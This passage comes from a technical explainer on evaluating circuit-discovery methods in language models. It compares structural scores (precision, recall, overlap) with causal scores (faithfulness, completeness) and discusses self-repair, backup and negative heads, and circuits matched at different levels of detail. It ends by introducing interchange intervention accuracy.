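Perfect recall guarantees completeness only if the parts outside the reference circuit are inert, meaning that ablating them never changes the score, whatever else is ablated. If they are inert and the circuit C contains the whole reference circuit, then removing the same set of parts K from C and from the full model M leaves C \ K and M \ K, which differ only in inert parts and so must score the same. A complete circuit can still lack perfect recall, because it can omit reference parts that have no effect on the task.

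Completeness also checks the reference circuit itself. A method that returned exactly Wang and colleagues' 26 heads would have perfect precision and recall against their circuit, but the greedy search would still find an incompleteness score of 3.09. When recall is high but completeness is poor, likely causes are a reference circuit that leaves something out, extra parts that hurt performance, or an ablation that disturbs the remaining parts.

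A reference circuit also reduces the computation needed to test completeness. If the experimenter knows from the algorithm that a missing part can stand in for certain recovered parts, they can remove exactly those parts and check whether the circuit and the model diverge. In the example, this means removing B₁, the only one of the four subsets whose removal reveals that the circuit is incomplete.

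## Why structural and causal scores disagree

A recovered circuit can contain almost all of the reference circuit and still fail at the task, or contain only half of the reference parts and do the task perfectly. Both happen in trained language models for several different reasons, so it helps to find the reason before deciding which score to believe.

### Overlap and faithfulness in GPT-2 Small

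Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit. Its normalised faithfulness was 0%, so it performed no better than the fully ablated model. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

Hanna and colleagues' results on subject-verb agreement suggest how this can happen. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with a circuit based on exact ablation effects than EAP-IG's circuit did, yet it was much less faithful, probably because EAP had missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP. The same edge may explain the IOI result, since a circuit can contain nearly all the heads in the published IOI circuit and still lack the first MLP, but they do not test this.

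EAP's circuits also included many heads with no incoming edges. Such a head receives only ablated inputs, so it carries no information about the prompt. Hanna and colleagues deleted these heads before testing, which removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge subject-verb circuits.

They also compared circuits across nine tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, Greater-Than, versions of Greater-Than with prices and with number sequences, choosing a stereotyped pronoun ("The nurse said that"), naming a country from its capital, naming a capital from its country, and naming the category something belongs to ("diamonds, and other"). For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85%, measured its Jaccard overlap with every other task's circuit, and ran it on every other task.

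Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation probably comes from circuits with little overlap, which mostly failed on each other's tasks, and from the heavily overlapping circuits for the Greater-Than variants, which worked on each other's. Moderate overlap did not reliably predict faithfulness. The category and capital-to-country circuits have a node overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-to-country task, while the capital-to-country circuit had only 0.20 on the category task.

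One reason is that Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions and faithfulness is not. Suppose one circuit has 100 nodes and another consists of 58 of them, so their overlap is 0.58. The larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, but the smaller one lacks 42 nodes that the larger circuit's task may need. The category circuit is much larger than the others. Hanna and colleagues tried recall, which depends on direction. It captured some of these differences but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as Greater-Than and categories.

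Agreement between whole rankings can be just as misleading. EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact-ablation ranking than EAP-IG's was, even though EAP-IG's circuits were often more faithful. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer only among the top 50 edges or so. Most edges hardly affect the task, so their order matters little to a circuit but dominates a correlation computed over all edges.

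### Backups and joint requirements

A missing vital edge explains high overlap with low faithfulness. The opposite pattern often comes from redundancy.

Suppose a model's output is on if component A or B is on, and both are on for the prompt. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a method that scores each component separately drops both, and recall and faithfulness are both 0. A greedy search such as ACDC ablates A, finds no change and leaves A ablated. Ablating B now turns the output off, so the search keeps B. The circuit {B} has 50% recall and 100% faithfulness. It is incomplete, because removing B turns off the circuit's output but not the full model's. If the search had started with B, it would have returned {A}.

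A mirror image of this problem arises in denoising, where a method starts from a run on a second prompt and restores signals from the original run, instead of ablating signals in the original run (noising). Suppose the output is on only if A and B are both on, and the second prompt turns both off. Restoring either one alone changes nothing, so scoring them separately again drops both. A greedy search restores A, finds no change and leaves A restored. Restoring B then turns the output on, so the search keeps only B. Recall is again 50%, but faithfulness is 0, because B cannot turn the output on while A is ablated.

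*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generalizes these cases by treating each component and its incoming edges as one of three gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums independent contributions.

| Gate with two inputs | Output with both on | With one on | With both off | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
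|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both | One or neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | One or neither | Both |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both | Both |

Running a method with both noising and denoising therefore lets us label each edge it finds. An edge found only by noising is labeled AND, one found only by denoising is labeled OR, and one found by both is labeled ADDER.

The two directions also have different goals. The goal of noising is to find a circuit that does the task with everything else ablated, which is faithfulness. Denoising keeps the circuit's edges at their values from the second prompt and restores everything else, and it succeeds if the output stays as it was on the second prompt. The rest of the model must therefore fail at the task without the circuit, which is almost the same as requiring a complement score of 0.

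Chen, Zhu and colleagues derive the smallest circuits that achieve perfect faithfulness and a perfect complement score, which they call completeness. Both scores require every edge into an ADDER gate. Faithfulness also requires every edge into an AND gate but only one into each OR gate, and completeness requires the reverse. If a reference circuit had two gates of each type with two edges into each gate, both smallest circuits would contain 10 of its 12 edges, so optimising either causal score together with size would cap recall at 83%.

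The labels were tested on IOI in GPT-2 Small by ablating one or both of two edges into the same component. Ablating one edge reduced an OR pair's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, only from 0.28 to 0.27. The effect fell from 0.50 to 0.04 or less for an AND pair, and from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36, depending on the edge, for an ADDER pair. These results are partly true by construction, because the labels were also assigned by ablating and restoring edges.

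The functions of the heads give more independent support. When ACDC was run both ways, nearly all OR gates received edges from heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class, as one would expect of backups. AND gates usually combined heads from different classes.

The labels depend on circuit size, though. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit has 60, at least 40 edges get the AND label regardless of their function. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore use circuits of equal size.

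### Combining the two directions

The method applies both interventions and adds or averages the results. For ACDC, it adds the change in output from ablating an edge in the original run to the change from restoring that edge in the second run. For EAP, it adds the gradients from the two prompts, and for Edge Pruning, it learns two sets of edge weights and averages them. This at most doubles the computation required.

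A small example shows why this helps EAP most. Let heads A and B each output 1 when on and 0 when off, and let an MLP turn their sum x into an OR by computing 1 − max(0, 1 − x). With both heads on, x is 2 and the output stays at 1 unless x falls below 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so EAP gives both heads a score of zero. With both heads off, x is 0 and the gradient is 1, so adding this gradient gives both heads a nonzero score.

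Averaging the gradient evenly from x = 0 to x = 2, roughly as EAP-IG does, gives each head a score of 0.5. An AND gate, max(0, x − 1), also gives each head 0.5. Averaged gradients can therefore recover the heads in both gates without showing which gate they form. Tan and colleagues make the related point that EAP-IG spreads interaction effects over individual edges instead of identifying which pairs interact.

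Apart from a factor of two and the choice of loss, the combined version of EAP matches a baseline that Hanna and colleagues had already tested, which averages gradients from the two prompts. EAP-IG was more faithful than that baseline on only one of their six main tasks.

The next table shows the model's accuracy on IOI after ablating a circuit of 1,000 edges. Lower accuracy is better, because it means the rest of the model cannot do the task.

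| Base method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Denoising alone accounts for most of the improvement, as expected, since this test measures nearly what denoising optimises. The advantage of combining it with noising is faithfulness. Denoising alone produced less faithful circuits, while the combined method was about as faithful as noising for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and more faithful for EAP.

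An appendix gives better evidence of completeness. Chen, Zhu and colleagues removed small random subsets from both the circuit and the model. With 30 subsets, the average incompleteness score was 0.3 for the combined method and between 1.2 and 1.6 for the original three. They use these figures to argue that the score is too noisy to rely on, but the gap is large, and the combined method doesn't optimise this score directly.

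Runs with different random seeds agreed only a little more. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by about 22 for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning.

### Self-repair

The backup heads in IOI copy the right name once the usual heads are removed, which shows that a trained model can have redundant parts. Later work found that this kind of compensation, called self-repair, is common and does not always involve a backup.

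*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways as a language model with 7 billion parameters completed factual statements. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's answer without passing through later layers. The ablation effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. On most prompts and in most layers, the direct effect was larger, even though ablation should do at least as much damage as losing the direct effect, since later layers lose an input too.

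McGrath and colleagues found that, in the examples they examined closely, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect. Later MLPs also contributed to the recovery, because they lowered the answer's logit less than they normally do. On average, these changes made up for only part of the ablation's effect. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for it to develop backups.

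Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A method that keeps heads with an ablation effect above 0.3 would drop this head, even though it contributes 0.5 in the intact model.

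They tested several families and sizes of model. They averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The self-repair was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads, the ablation effect had no clear relation to the direct effect, and on some tokens the model did better after the ablation. A fixed correction, such as dividing ablation effects by 0.4, would therefore not recover the direct effects.

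Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, which makes everything left in it count for more. If S′ is the factor after ablation, and no later component changes its output, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

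Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half of the direct effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Normalisation would matter less for a logit difference, which is usually smaller than the logit itself. If the original difference is 4 and the other values stay the same, the change is −0.43.

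They also traced the contribution of MLPs to small sets of neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. When the head's output disappears, these neurons erase less. The neurons involved differ between prompts.

Backup heads, erasing neurons and normalisation affect scoring differently. If the reference circuit includes a backup head, missing it lowers recall. Erasing neurons are hard to score at the level of whole MLPs, because an MLP may be in the circuit for other reasons. Normalisation has no node or edge of its own in the usual graph, so structural scores cannot capture it, and adding components to the circuit cannot fix the mismatch between structural and causal scores.

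### Negative heads

The negative heads in IOI, which suppress the name that other heads have copied, also contribute to self-repair because they have less to suppress once the copying heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda credit McDougall and colleagues with showing that this explains part of the backup behaviour in IOI.

Methods that maximise the task score leave out negative heads, which lower that score. Suppose four heads contribute +3, +1.5, +0.5 and −1.5 to the logit difference, for a total of 3.5. Choosing the heads with the highest signed effects gives a circuit of the three positive heads, with a logit difference of 5. This circuit recovers 143% of the model's score but has a recall of 75%. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by choosing the edges with the largest absolute effects. They argue that negative heads belong in the circuit because they are a significant part of what the model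 does.

Omitting a negative head can also hide the omission of a positive one. The circuit with only the +3 and +0.5 heads has a logit difference of 3.5, the same as the model's, so its faithfulness is 100% even though its recall is 50%. It also passes the completeness test, because removing any subset of its heads from both the circuit and the model leaves them with equal logit differences. For example, removing the +3 head leaves 0.5 in both. The complement score is 0 because the two missing heads cancel. The error appears only on a prompt where they don't cancel. If they contributed +1 and −2 there, the circuit's logit difference would be 1 higher than the model's.

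Higher faithfulness does not always mean a better circuit. On the category task, EAP-IG with a KL objective found a fully faithful circuit, while circuits based on exact ablation effects were much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have reached full faithfulness by missing important negative heads.

### Diagnosing a disagreement

In the following table, "structural" means precision and recall against the reference circuit, and "causal" means faithfulness.

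| Structural | Causal | Likely causes | Experiment to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The circuit is right, or the method and the reference share a mistake | Repeat with another ablation and new prompts, and remove parts that have known backups |
| High | Low | A vital edge is missing, the reference lacks something, or the ablation does unrelated damage | Test the reference circuit itself, then add the missing edges one at a time |
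| Low | High | Backups, cancelling parts, idle parts in the reference, or a shortcut created by ablation | Ablate the missing and recovered parts in the full model, separately and together |
| Low | Low | A poor search, too few prompts, or a task definition that doesn't fit the reference | Test the reference circuit, then rerun the method with exact effects and more prompts |

When a recovered circuit has high structural scores but low faithfulness, measuring the reference circuit's faithfulness distinguishes between most of the possible explanations. If the reference is faithful, the recovered circuit is missing something in it, and adding the missing edges back will show what. If the reference is also unfaithful, the problem is in the reference or the ablation. If switching between zero and resample ablation raises the score a lot, that suggests the ablation is the problem. If the score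 is low under both, the reference probably leaves something out, as the IOI circuit leaves out the first MLP.

A faithful circuit with low structural scores takes more work. Let R be the reference parts that the method missed and C the circuit it found. Each explanation predicts a different pattern when the experimenter ablates these groups in the full model:

| Explanation | Ablate R | Ablate C | Ablate both |
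|---|---|---|---|
| R is a backup for C | No change | No change | Fails |
| R is idle | No change | Fails | Fails |
| Parts of R cancel | No change as a group, but changes when ablated singly | Fails | Fails |
| C works only because of the ablation | Fails | No change, or improves | Fails |

The three-edge IOI circuit that Chen, Jin and colleagues found under zero ablation may belong in the last row of the table. It runs through a negative head, so removing it from the intact model might well improve the score. Real results will be less clear-cut than the table, because backups may be partial and self-repair can make a useful part appear to have no effect. Experimenters should therefore also measure direct effects and look at individual prompts as well as averages.

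If structural and causal scores are both low, the method is the first thing to suspect, but confirming this requires a faithful reference circuit. High scores on both don't prove that the recovered circuit is correct either. For example, if the method and the researchers who made the reference circuit both ablated one component at a time, they may have missed the same backup components.

### Whether causal scores should overrule structural ones

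Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model. If the circuit doesn't behave like the model, its resemblance to an earlier circuit matters little, especially when people made the earlier one by hand and may have left things out. Structural scores also give a vital edge the same weight as a trivial one. Hanna and colleagues allow that overlap might measure completeness, but they would prefer a measure that doesn't require a reference circuit.

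A causal score covers only the interventions and prompts tested. The circuit {B} in the OR example is perfectly faithful, but disabling B does not remove the behaviour. The circuit with two cancelling heads missing passes every causal test on one prompt but fails on another. Computing recall reveals the missing parts in both cases without searching over subsets or prompts, if the reference circuit includes them.

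The case for trusting causal scores over structural ones is much stronger when faithfulness is low than when it is high. A circuit with low faithfulness under several reasonable ablations does not explain the behaviour, however much it overlaps with the reference. But high faithfulness does not show that the reference parts missing from the circuit are unnecessary. To show that, the experimenter has to ablate those parts in the full model, both alone and together with the parts the method found.

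Networks trained to contain known circuits should be the best place to study disagreements between structural and causal scores, but current ones produce few. In most of Gupta and colleagues' 16 main InterpBench models, the output depends fully on every circuit node, so no node has a working backup, and a method that misses backups scores no worse on these models. A program that computes the same variable twice but needs only one copy would be a harder test, and its backup would be known in advance.

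## Matching circuits drawn at different levels of detail

Precision and recall only make sense if both circuits are subgraphs of the same graph, and often they are not. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as heads at particular token positions, ACDC usually returns edges into a head's query, key and value inputs, and other methods return neurons or latents. To compare such circuits, researchers have to redraw at least one of them, and how they redraw it can change recall from 1/3 to 1 even though the method found the same thing.

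### Refining and merging

Suppose the reference circuit has one edge from head A to head B. The recovered circuit splits B's input into query, key and value, and keeps only the edge from A to B's key.

- Refining redraws the coarser circuit in the finer graph. The reference edge becomes three edges, of which the method found one, so recall is 1/3 and precision is 1.
- Merging redraws the finer circuit in the coarser graph. The key edge becomes an edge from A to B, so recall and precision are both 1.

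To write the rules in general, let φ(e) be the coarse edge that contains the fine edge e. Let R be a coarse reference circuit and C a fine recovered one. R′ is the set of all fine edges contained in R's edges, and φ(C) is the set of coarse edges with at least one part in C. Then

refined recall = |C ∩ R′| / |R′|

refined precision = |C ∩ R′| / |C|

merged recall = |φ(C) ∩ R| / |R|

merged precision = |φ(C) ∩ R| / |φ(C)|

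If every coarse edge has m parts, refined recall is between 1/m of merged recall and merged recall itself. In practice the number of parts varies, because edges into heads split into three and edges into an MLP or the output do not split. Refining therefore gives each edge into a head three times the weight of any other edge. For example, a reference might consist of one edge from A to head B and one from A to the output. If a method finds all three parts of the first edge but misses the second, refined recall is 3/4 and merged recall is 1/2.

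Merging edges can lower or raise precision. A circuit with three correct edges from A into head B and one wrong edge from A into another head has a precision of 3/4 after refining and 1/2 after merging. If it instead has one correct edge into B and three wrong edges into the other head, its precision is 1/4 after refining and 1/2 after merging.

The choice of rule depends on what the coarse edge means. Refining assumes that B uses A's output through all three inputs, while merging assumes only that it uses at least one. If the researchers put the edge in the reference because ablating it changed the output, they have evidence only that B uses at least one of the inputs, and they don't know which. The recall of the method that returned the key edge could then be 1 if B uses only its key input, 1/3 if it uses all three, or 0 if it uses only its query.

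Merging is therefore safer for a reference made this way, but it can give full credit to the wrong mechanism. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit distinguishes edges into a head's query from edges into its key and value. If a method returns a value edge where the reference has a query edge, an input that steers the head's attention is misidentified as one that supplies information to copy, and the merged score would not show the mistake.

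Merging also rewards a method for spreading its edges across many connections. Suppose the reference has 12 connections between heads, each with three parts, and the method may return 12 fine edges. Merged recall is 1 if it returns one part of each connection, but 1/3 if it returns all three parts of four connections. Refined recall is 12/36 in both cases. Refining has the opposite weakness. It counts every part of a reference edge as correct, so it never penalises a method for including parts that B does not use.

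Merging fine edges into coarse ones also raises the level of agreement expected by chance. If a random circuit contains a share p of the fine edges, it includes at least one of the m fine edges that make up a coarse edge with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p at 3%, this probability is 9% for three fine edges and 46% for twenty. A coarse edge has twenty parts when, for example, the fine graph has a separate copy of each edge for each of twenty token positions. A fair baseline comes from merging random fine circuits of the same size rather than drawing random coarse ones.

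If a method ranks edges, each coarse edge can be given the highest score among the finer edges it combines. This produces the same circuits as applying a threshold to the finer edges first and then merging them. Adding the scores instead can hide an important edge. For example, if the key edge scores +0.4 and the value edge scores −0.4, their sum is zero.

### When neither circuit is finer

Sometimes each circuit has a distinction that the other lacks. For example, on the 14-token Mary and John prompt, the reference might show A feeding B at the second "John" without separating B's inputs, while the recovered circuit shows A feeding B's key without separating positions.

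Merging both circuits down to plain heads leaves each with the same single edge, so their Jaccard overlap is 1. Splitting both by input and position gives the reference three edges (query, key and value at one position) and the recovered circuit 14 edges (the key at every position). They share one edge, so recall is 1/3, precision is 1/14 and Jaccard overlap is 1/16.

An overlap of 1/16 mostly reflects distinctions that neither circuit was drawn to show, so the merged score is fairer. But merging can discard real findings. In the docstring task, the researchers who found the circuit considered each token position separately and found that one head in layer 1 does different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues point out that ACDC's output can't show this, because their graph has a single copy of the head for all positions. A merged comparison counts the head as correct even if the method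 detected only one of its jobs.

### From nodes to edges

Some methods select nodes but not the edges between them. To score these methods on edges, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two retained nodes as selected. Miller and colleagues object that this can make it impossible to rank edges correctly, since an edge between two important nodes can itself be unimportant.

In the compiled network for fractions of "x", the reference circuit has four nodes and three edges. A method that selects exactly these nodes gets all six edges between them, so recall is 1 but precision is only 1/2. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, including edges to idle components, gives ten edges and lowers precision to 3/10.

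These two conversions produce circuits that behave identically when tested but differ in precision. An edge from a selected node to an unselected one cannot affect the output, because the test overwrites everything the unselected node sends on. The conversion rule can therefore change a structural score without changing any causal score.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to convert InterpBench's circuits, which are defined and tested by node, because their evaluator ablates edges. They found that copying only the edges listed in a reference circuit could leave out signals that the node version transmits, so they kept every outgoing edge of each retained node. On ten tasks, under resample, mean and zero ablation, the converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals at every scored position, with logits that differed by less than 10⁻¹². They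 left out one IOI model because they could not resolve its conversion.

The node circuits still work after conversion, but they become much larger. In one task, 30 listed edges become 587, and in another, 10 become 72. A method that returned exactly the 30 listed edges would have a recall of 5% against the converted circuit, even though many of the 587 edges lead to nodes outside the circuit and cannot affect its output. The converted circuit is a good way to run the reference, as Geng and colleagues do, but it is a poor list of correct edges.

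The docstring circuit also has a larger and a smaller version. Its discoverers tested eight heads with all their connections, which Conmy and colleagues count as 464 edges. The discoverers also suggested a version with specific connections, which has 37 edges, but they had no software to test it. A method that recovered exactly those 37 edges would have only 8% recall against the larger version. The larger version is somewhat closer to the full model, with a KL divergence of 0.83 compared with 1.1, so faithfulness alone would favour the less specific version.

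Scoring by node avoids the conversion but can change the results. On IOI, with KL divergence as the objective, Conmy and colleagues report that Head Importance Score for Pruning has an AUROC of 0.79 for edges and 0.67 for nodes, while ACDC has an AUROC of 0.87 for edges and 0.88 for nodes.

### One circuit with two edge counts

Two papers can give different sizes for the same circuit even when both count edges. Conmy and colleagues report 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, while Geng and colleagues report 963 "executable" edges. The difference of 78 edges equals three for each of the circuit's 26 heads.

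The edge count for the full model suggests why. Conmy and colleagues in one place count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small, but the model has only 32,491 connections between components when query, key and value inputs are separate. The difference is 432, or three for each of the model's 144 heads, so the extra edges are probably links inside each head, from its three inputs to the head itself. Miller and colleagues note that their software leaves out the "direct computation" and "placeholder" edges that the ACDC software counts, which fits this explanation.

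Internal links make little difference to the IOI circuit but could matter in a small one. The docstring circuit has 37 edges by one count and 24 by the other. If the 13 extra edges are also internal, a method that uses the right inputs of the right heads finds them almost automatically. If it found all 13 but only 12 of the other 24, its recall would be 25/37 (68%) with the extra edges counted and 12/24 (50%) without them.

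### Testing components or connections

The same ambiguity affects faithfulness. A circuit given as a list of edges can be tested by keeping only those edges intact, or by keeping every outgoing edge of the components that appear in it.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the difference on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model sees five words, then a target word, then ten distractors, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. To see whether the model uses different circuits for rare and common words, they ran ACDC on sequences from each of four word-frequency ranges and on a mixed sample. They then tested the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions.

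With only these shared edges intact, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models. Keeping all outgoing edges of the same components raised it to between 0.51 and 0.99. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this gap "inflation" and argue that comparisons between circuits should use edge-level tests.

These figures do not measure the error in an ordinary faithfulness score, because they are for the shared edges, which form an incomplete circuit, especially in the largest model. In the four larger models, ACDC's complete circuits averaged an edge-level accuracy of 0.88 to 0.96 on the condition they came from, so extra edges could raise those averages by at most 0.12.

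The higher score is also "inflated" only if the claim is about edges. Keeping all outgoing edges tests whether the selected components are sufficient when every connection between them is intact. In the largest model, the components are nearly sufficient, but the shared edges between them are not. A paper that only identifies a set of heads and MLPs could fairly report the higher score, but one that also specifies the edges between them should report the lower score.

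### Graphs with learned nodes

Merging requires each fine part to belong to exactly one coarse part, as each neuron belongs to one MLP. The latents of an SAE trained on the residual stream don't meet this requirement, because the stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.

Cross-layer transcoders cause a more serious problem. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activation it reads. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Researchers connect the latents into a graph to explain the model's answer to a prompt.

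*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests such graphs on a toy model that computes Boolean functions through a known circuit. The transcoders could rewrite multi-step circuits as sums of single-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model computed the answer. Common sparsity penalties could encourage this.

Suppose MLP 1 writes p when inputs a and b are both on, and MLP 2 reads p and writes q, which gives the answer. An accurate transcoder would have one latent for p and another for q. But a transcoder could also take a shortcut, using a single latent that reads a and b and writes both p and q. When a and b are on, the accurate version has two active latents and the shortcut has one, so a penalty on the number of active latents favours the shortcut.

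The true circuit has three edges: input to MLP 1, MLP 1 to MLP 2, and MLP 2 to output. The transcoder's graph has two edges, from the input to one latent and from that latent to the output. Recall is 1/3 whether we assign the latent to MLP 1, where it reads, or to MLP 2, where it writes q. Either way, the graph lacks the edge from MLP 1 to MLP 2, which carries the intermediate step.

A partial-credit rule should not hide this error, because the error leads to a wrong prediction. If an experimenter erases p after MLP 1, q disappears from the model, but according to the transcoder's graph, q should remain. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs cannot reveal this difference.

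The paper also presents preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. At least one of the two explanations can therefore mislead, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

### Partial credit and how to game it

Exact matching is often too strict. Several methods give credit for a near match, but each can reward a poor circuit.

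Merged graphs count a connection as correct even when the method finds the wrong input or position. For example, if all the heads in a layer are one node, any head in the right layer counts as correct. The easiest way to inflate the score is to choose the level of detail after seeing the results, so evaluators should fix it in advance.

A second scheme scores functional groups, such as the seven classes of heads in the IOI circuit, and counts a group as found if the method recovers at least one of its heads. This suits backup heads, because a method that finds one of two interchangeable heads has found the function. In the main IOI example from Conmy and colleagues, ACDC returned nine heads, all in the reference circuit and from three classes. Head recall is 9/26, or 35%, and class recall is 3/7, or 43%. But a method that found only one head from each class would have 27% head recall and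 100% class recall, even if the heads it missed contributed most of the circuit's effect. Class recall also depends on how earlier researchers grouped the heads.

Scoring edges between groups can also help. Splitting an arrow between a group of three heads and a group of four into individual edges gives it 12 times the weight of an arrow between two single heads. Scoring each arrow as one edge gives both the same weight.

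Path overlap gives credit for a reference edge from A to B if the recovered circuit has any path from A to B. This is useful for IOI, where Wang and colleagues treated MLPs as part of the connections between heads. If a method returns one edge from A to an MLP and another from the MLP to B, edge matching counts two false positives and a miss, although the circuits agree. But path overlap is easy to game. In the six-node network for fractions of "x", a chain of five edges through all the nodes creates a path between every pair, so it gets credit for all 15 possible edges. A path should count only if every node between A and B is one that the reference leaves out on principle, such as the MLPs in IOI.

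A stricter version compares complete paths from input to output. GPT-2 Small has about 10¹⁷ of these at the level of heads and MLPs, because in each layer a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. A computer can count the paths that two circuits share without listing them, but Miller and colleagues note that testing a circuit path by path is often intractable. One extra edge in the middle of a circuit can also add thousands of wrong paths, and one missing edge can remove most of the correct ones.

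Weighting edges by their effect when ablated avoids having to decide whether a coarse edge from A to B stands for one of B's inputs (query, key or value) or all three. If ablating the edge to B's key changes 18% of outputs, and ablating the query and value edges changes 1% each, a method that finds only the key edge gets 90% of the credit. However, edges around bottlenecks get most of the weight. Almost everything in GPT-2 Small depends on the first MLP, so a method can score well on any task by returning the edges around it. Comparing the effects with those on an unrelated task would expose this. Backup components would still get no weight, because ablating one alone doesn't change the output.

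I would not combine these schemes into a single score, because credit for finding the right layer could then offset getting the mechanism wrong.

### Reporting when no level is privileged

It is best to report precision and recall at every level of detail that both circuits can support, from coarse to fine. For example, suppose the reference has edges from head A to head B's key, from A to head C's value, and from B to C's query. A method finds the first and last edges but connects A to C's query instead of its value. Recall is 3/3 for heads, 3/3 for connections between heads and 2/3 for specific inputs. Together, these scores show that the method found the right heads and connections but got one input wrong. Reporting only one of them could hide or exaggerate the error.

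An evaluation should report the chance score and the number of candidate edges at each level of detail, and whether that number includes links inside heads. If the reference doesn't specify a finer distinction, the evaluation should either leave those edges unscored or report the lowest and highest scores they allow. If a method's nodes were converted to edges, the evaluation should include the conversion rule. The faithfulness test should ablate the same units used to describe the circuit.

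Only some conclusions hold at several levels of detail. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges shared by all five of their conditions made up between 15% and 66% of all the edges ACDC selected in any condition, depending on the model. Yet these shared edges connected 48% to 91% of the circuits' nodes. Whether rare and common words appear to use the same circuit therefore depends heavily on whether edges or nodes are compared. Sheng and Fu's result for their proof-prediction models was more stable. They ranked training conditions by the relative size of the resulting circuits, and the order was the same whether each head's query and key had one shared node or two separate nodes. The ranking can therefore be reported without choosing between the two graphs, but a report of each circuit's size still needs to specify the graph.

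## Interchange intervention accuracy

A circuit can contain the right parts without showing what those parts compute. When the known answer is an algorithm instead of a list of edges, researchers can test what the parts compute. They pick a variable in the algorithm and a place in the network that may hold it, change both in the same way, and check whether the algorithm and the network still produce the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the outputs match.

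### An algorithm, a network and a map

IIA is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a complicated one. Here the simple model is an algorithm with named variables and the complicated one is a network. A map assigns each variable to a location in the network, such as the output of one MLP at one token position. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that map if changing the value at a location always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable.

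Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this definition into an experiment. Their first example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes a = x + y at some place L, then adds z. The test has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6). Record the value of a, which is 9, and the activation at L.
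2. Run both on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but overwrite a with 9 and the activation at L with the recorded one.
3. Compare the outputs. The algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should too.

If the network answers 6, the swap had no effect. If it answers 15, L probably carries z as well.

This swap is resample ablation, usually called an interchange intervention in this setting. The experimenter now predicts the exact output, not just whether it will change.

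Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the score as an average over pairs of inputs:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ [A(b, V ← s) = N(b, L ← s)]

Here n is the number of ordered pairs of a base b and a source s. A(b, V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when variable V takes its value from s, and N(b, L ← s) is the network's answer on b when place L takes its activation from s. The square bracket is 1 if the output and the answer are equal and 0 otherwise. Most tasks have too many inputs to try every pair, so researchers usually test a sample of pairs.

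Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first guesses an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. The search is necessary because information often exists in places where the network doesn't use it. In an experiment on logical relations between sentences, Geiger and colleagues trained classifiers to read a variable from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The classifiers succeeded at nearly every place tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

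### All 64 pairs of a small example

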